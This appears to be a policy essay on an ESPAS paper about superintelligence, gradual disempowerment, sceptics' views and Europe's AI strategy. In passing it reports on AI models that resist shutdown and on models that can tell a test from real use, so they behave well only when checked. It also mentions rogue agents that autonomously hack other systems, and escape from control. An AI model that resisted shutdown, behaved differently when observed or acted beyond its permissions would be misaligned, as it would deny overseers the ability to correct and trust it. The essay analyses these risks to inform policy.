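The remedies in the ESPAS paper also lack detail. The paper recommends quicker EU decisions, research on safety and alignment, and international cooperation to "better explore potential risks and advantages" of superintelligence. These are sensible, but none covers what to do if a test showed a model resisting shutdown. Nor does the paper mention the AI Act's Code of Practice, which had dealt with loss of control four months earlier. The European Commission at least names the Code as a promising standard for the safety of advanced AI.

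### Losing influence without a takeover

A newer argument, made by Jan Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is that people could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI supplied the labour and much of the tax base, and made most of the decisions, those institutions would have less reason to heed what people want. RAND Europe calls this "passive loss of control", as opposed to the active kind in which a system seizes power.

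ESPAS describes nearly every part of this argument. It expects people to oversee AI agents rather than do the work themselves, officials to trust AI outputs too much, and skills to fade from disuse. It warns that job losses could enrich those who control the technology, and that AI in government could weaken democratic control over policy. It also rejects the idea that people on a universal income would be free for creative work, because AI could take over that work as well. But ESPAS makes these points separately, in sections on governance, skills and the economy, and uses "loss of control" only for superintelligence.

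Joining them would have exposed a weakness in the remedy ESPAS recommends most often, which is to keep a human in charge. A hypothetical benefits office that decides 1,000 claims a day with AI help would need about 21 full-time reviewers if each check took ten minutes. If AI let the office handle 10,000 claims a day with the same staff, each claim would get one minute. A human would still approve every decision, which might satisfy the law, but would no longer be deciding very much. An office that insisted on ten minutes would need about 208 reviewers and would look wasteful compared with neighbouring offices. Training and well-designed screens, which ESPAS proposes, would help reviewers use their one minute better but would not restore the other nine.

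I think this is the stronger half of the paper's case, at least for a European audience, because it depends on trends that ESPAS documents elsewhere. It is also harder to call existential, because voters and governments can reverse a bad staffing decision while they still have the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that voters and governments would lose that power before they noticed.

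### What the sceptics dispute

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view that superintelligence is approaching in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, and argue that people can limit that power through audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and shutdown mechanisms. They add that a system with badly distorted aims would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

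That answer works well against the crude version of the argument, in which a machine takes an order too literally and causes a catastrophe, but less well against a system that behaves well whenever someone is checking. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for a serious loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring.

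Loss of control has since occurred outside the laboratory. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the things Europeans have witnessed, alongside Russian attacks and wildfires. Such incidents show that developers can lose control of an agent for a time, but not that the loss could become permanent, which matters most for existential risk.

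Sceptics can also accept that AI will keep improving quickly. RAND Europe summarises the "normal technology" view as holding that friction within organisations and institutions limits AI's effect on the world. The disagreement is therefore more about how much time people will have to respond than about how capable AI becomes. Slow adoption in hospitals and ministries would give people there more time, but it offers little protection inside AI companies, which can use their newest models first.

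ESPAS cites the sceptical economist Daron Acemoglu but misreports his estimate in a way that weakens his point. It gives his estimate for the United States as 1 to 1.8% in annual growth over ten years, whereas RAND Europe gives it as 1.1 to 1.6% in total over the decade. An extra 1 to 1.8% every year would compound to between 10 and 20%, roughly ten times as much, which would hardly be a moderate forecast.

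### Catching up with a technology one fears

ESPAS writes that superintelligence is not inevitable and that rules made afterwards may not fix the damage. It also writes that the EU "should not give up on catching up on general-purpose AI". In its chapter on opportunities, ESPAS even welcomes quantum computing because it could accelerate the development of AGI, although in the next chapter it doubts that this development can be controlled.

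The paper's plan to catch up is partly defensible because it envisages smaller models, trained on limited but good data, which would not cause humanity to lose control of civilisation. The paper also concedes that the plan needs more discussion. But it describes a path on which ever stronger generative models lead towards AGI, and AGI perhaps to superintelligence. A plan to catch up along that path needs a stopping point, and the paper doesn't name one.

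Without one, Europe might add to a race. RAND Europe warns that states afraid of falling behind may relax safeguards and shorten testing, and ESPAS reports that competition may make risk management a lower priority. A third serious contender would give the other two another reason to hurry. The effect would probably be small, since by RAND Europe's figures European models trail the leaders by six to twelve months and Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power. The same figures suggest that catching up would not give Europe much influence soon.

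The case for Europe building AI is that it cannot otherwise shape the technology. ESPAS argues that those who lag have less say over standards. CFG's *AI Preparedness* applies this to safety, arguing that Europe needs real research capability to be credible in setting global standards. It proposes a jointly governed "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, that would train models and study their safety. It also recommends that Europe develop tools rival powers could use to verify each other's promises. CFG chose these proposals from more than forty ideas by having evaluators judge how each would fare in five possible futures, including an arms race, so the selection depends on the quality of their judgement.

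The reply is partly right. RAND Europe takes the signatures on the Code of Practice as proof that Europe can set standards without hosting the leading AI companies. Enforcing those standards is harder, because Europe needs people who can examine a frontier model and enough computing power to test it, though it does not need to train a rival model. RAND Europe finds that the EU's AI Office has fewer resources and a less focused mandate than its British counterpart, and that gap would be much cheaper to close than the gap in models. It leaves open whether Europe should build frontier models at all. The European Commission is already going ahead with a Frontier AI Initiative, whose stated aims are competitiveness, sovereignty and security.

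If Europe does build such models, the hardest choice will be how open to make them. ESPAS wants European AI to rest on open-source technology, with safeguards against criminals who might exploit it. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, nobody can recall the copies. Publishing a model capable enough to escape control would be the kind of irreversible step the authors warn about, so any test for loss of control would have to happen before publication.
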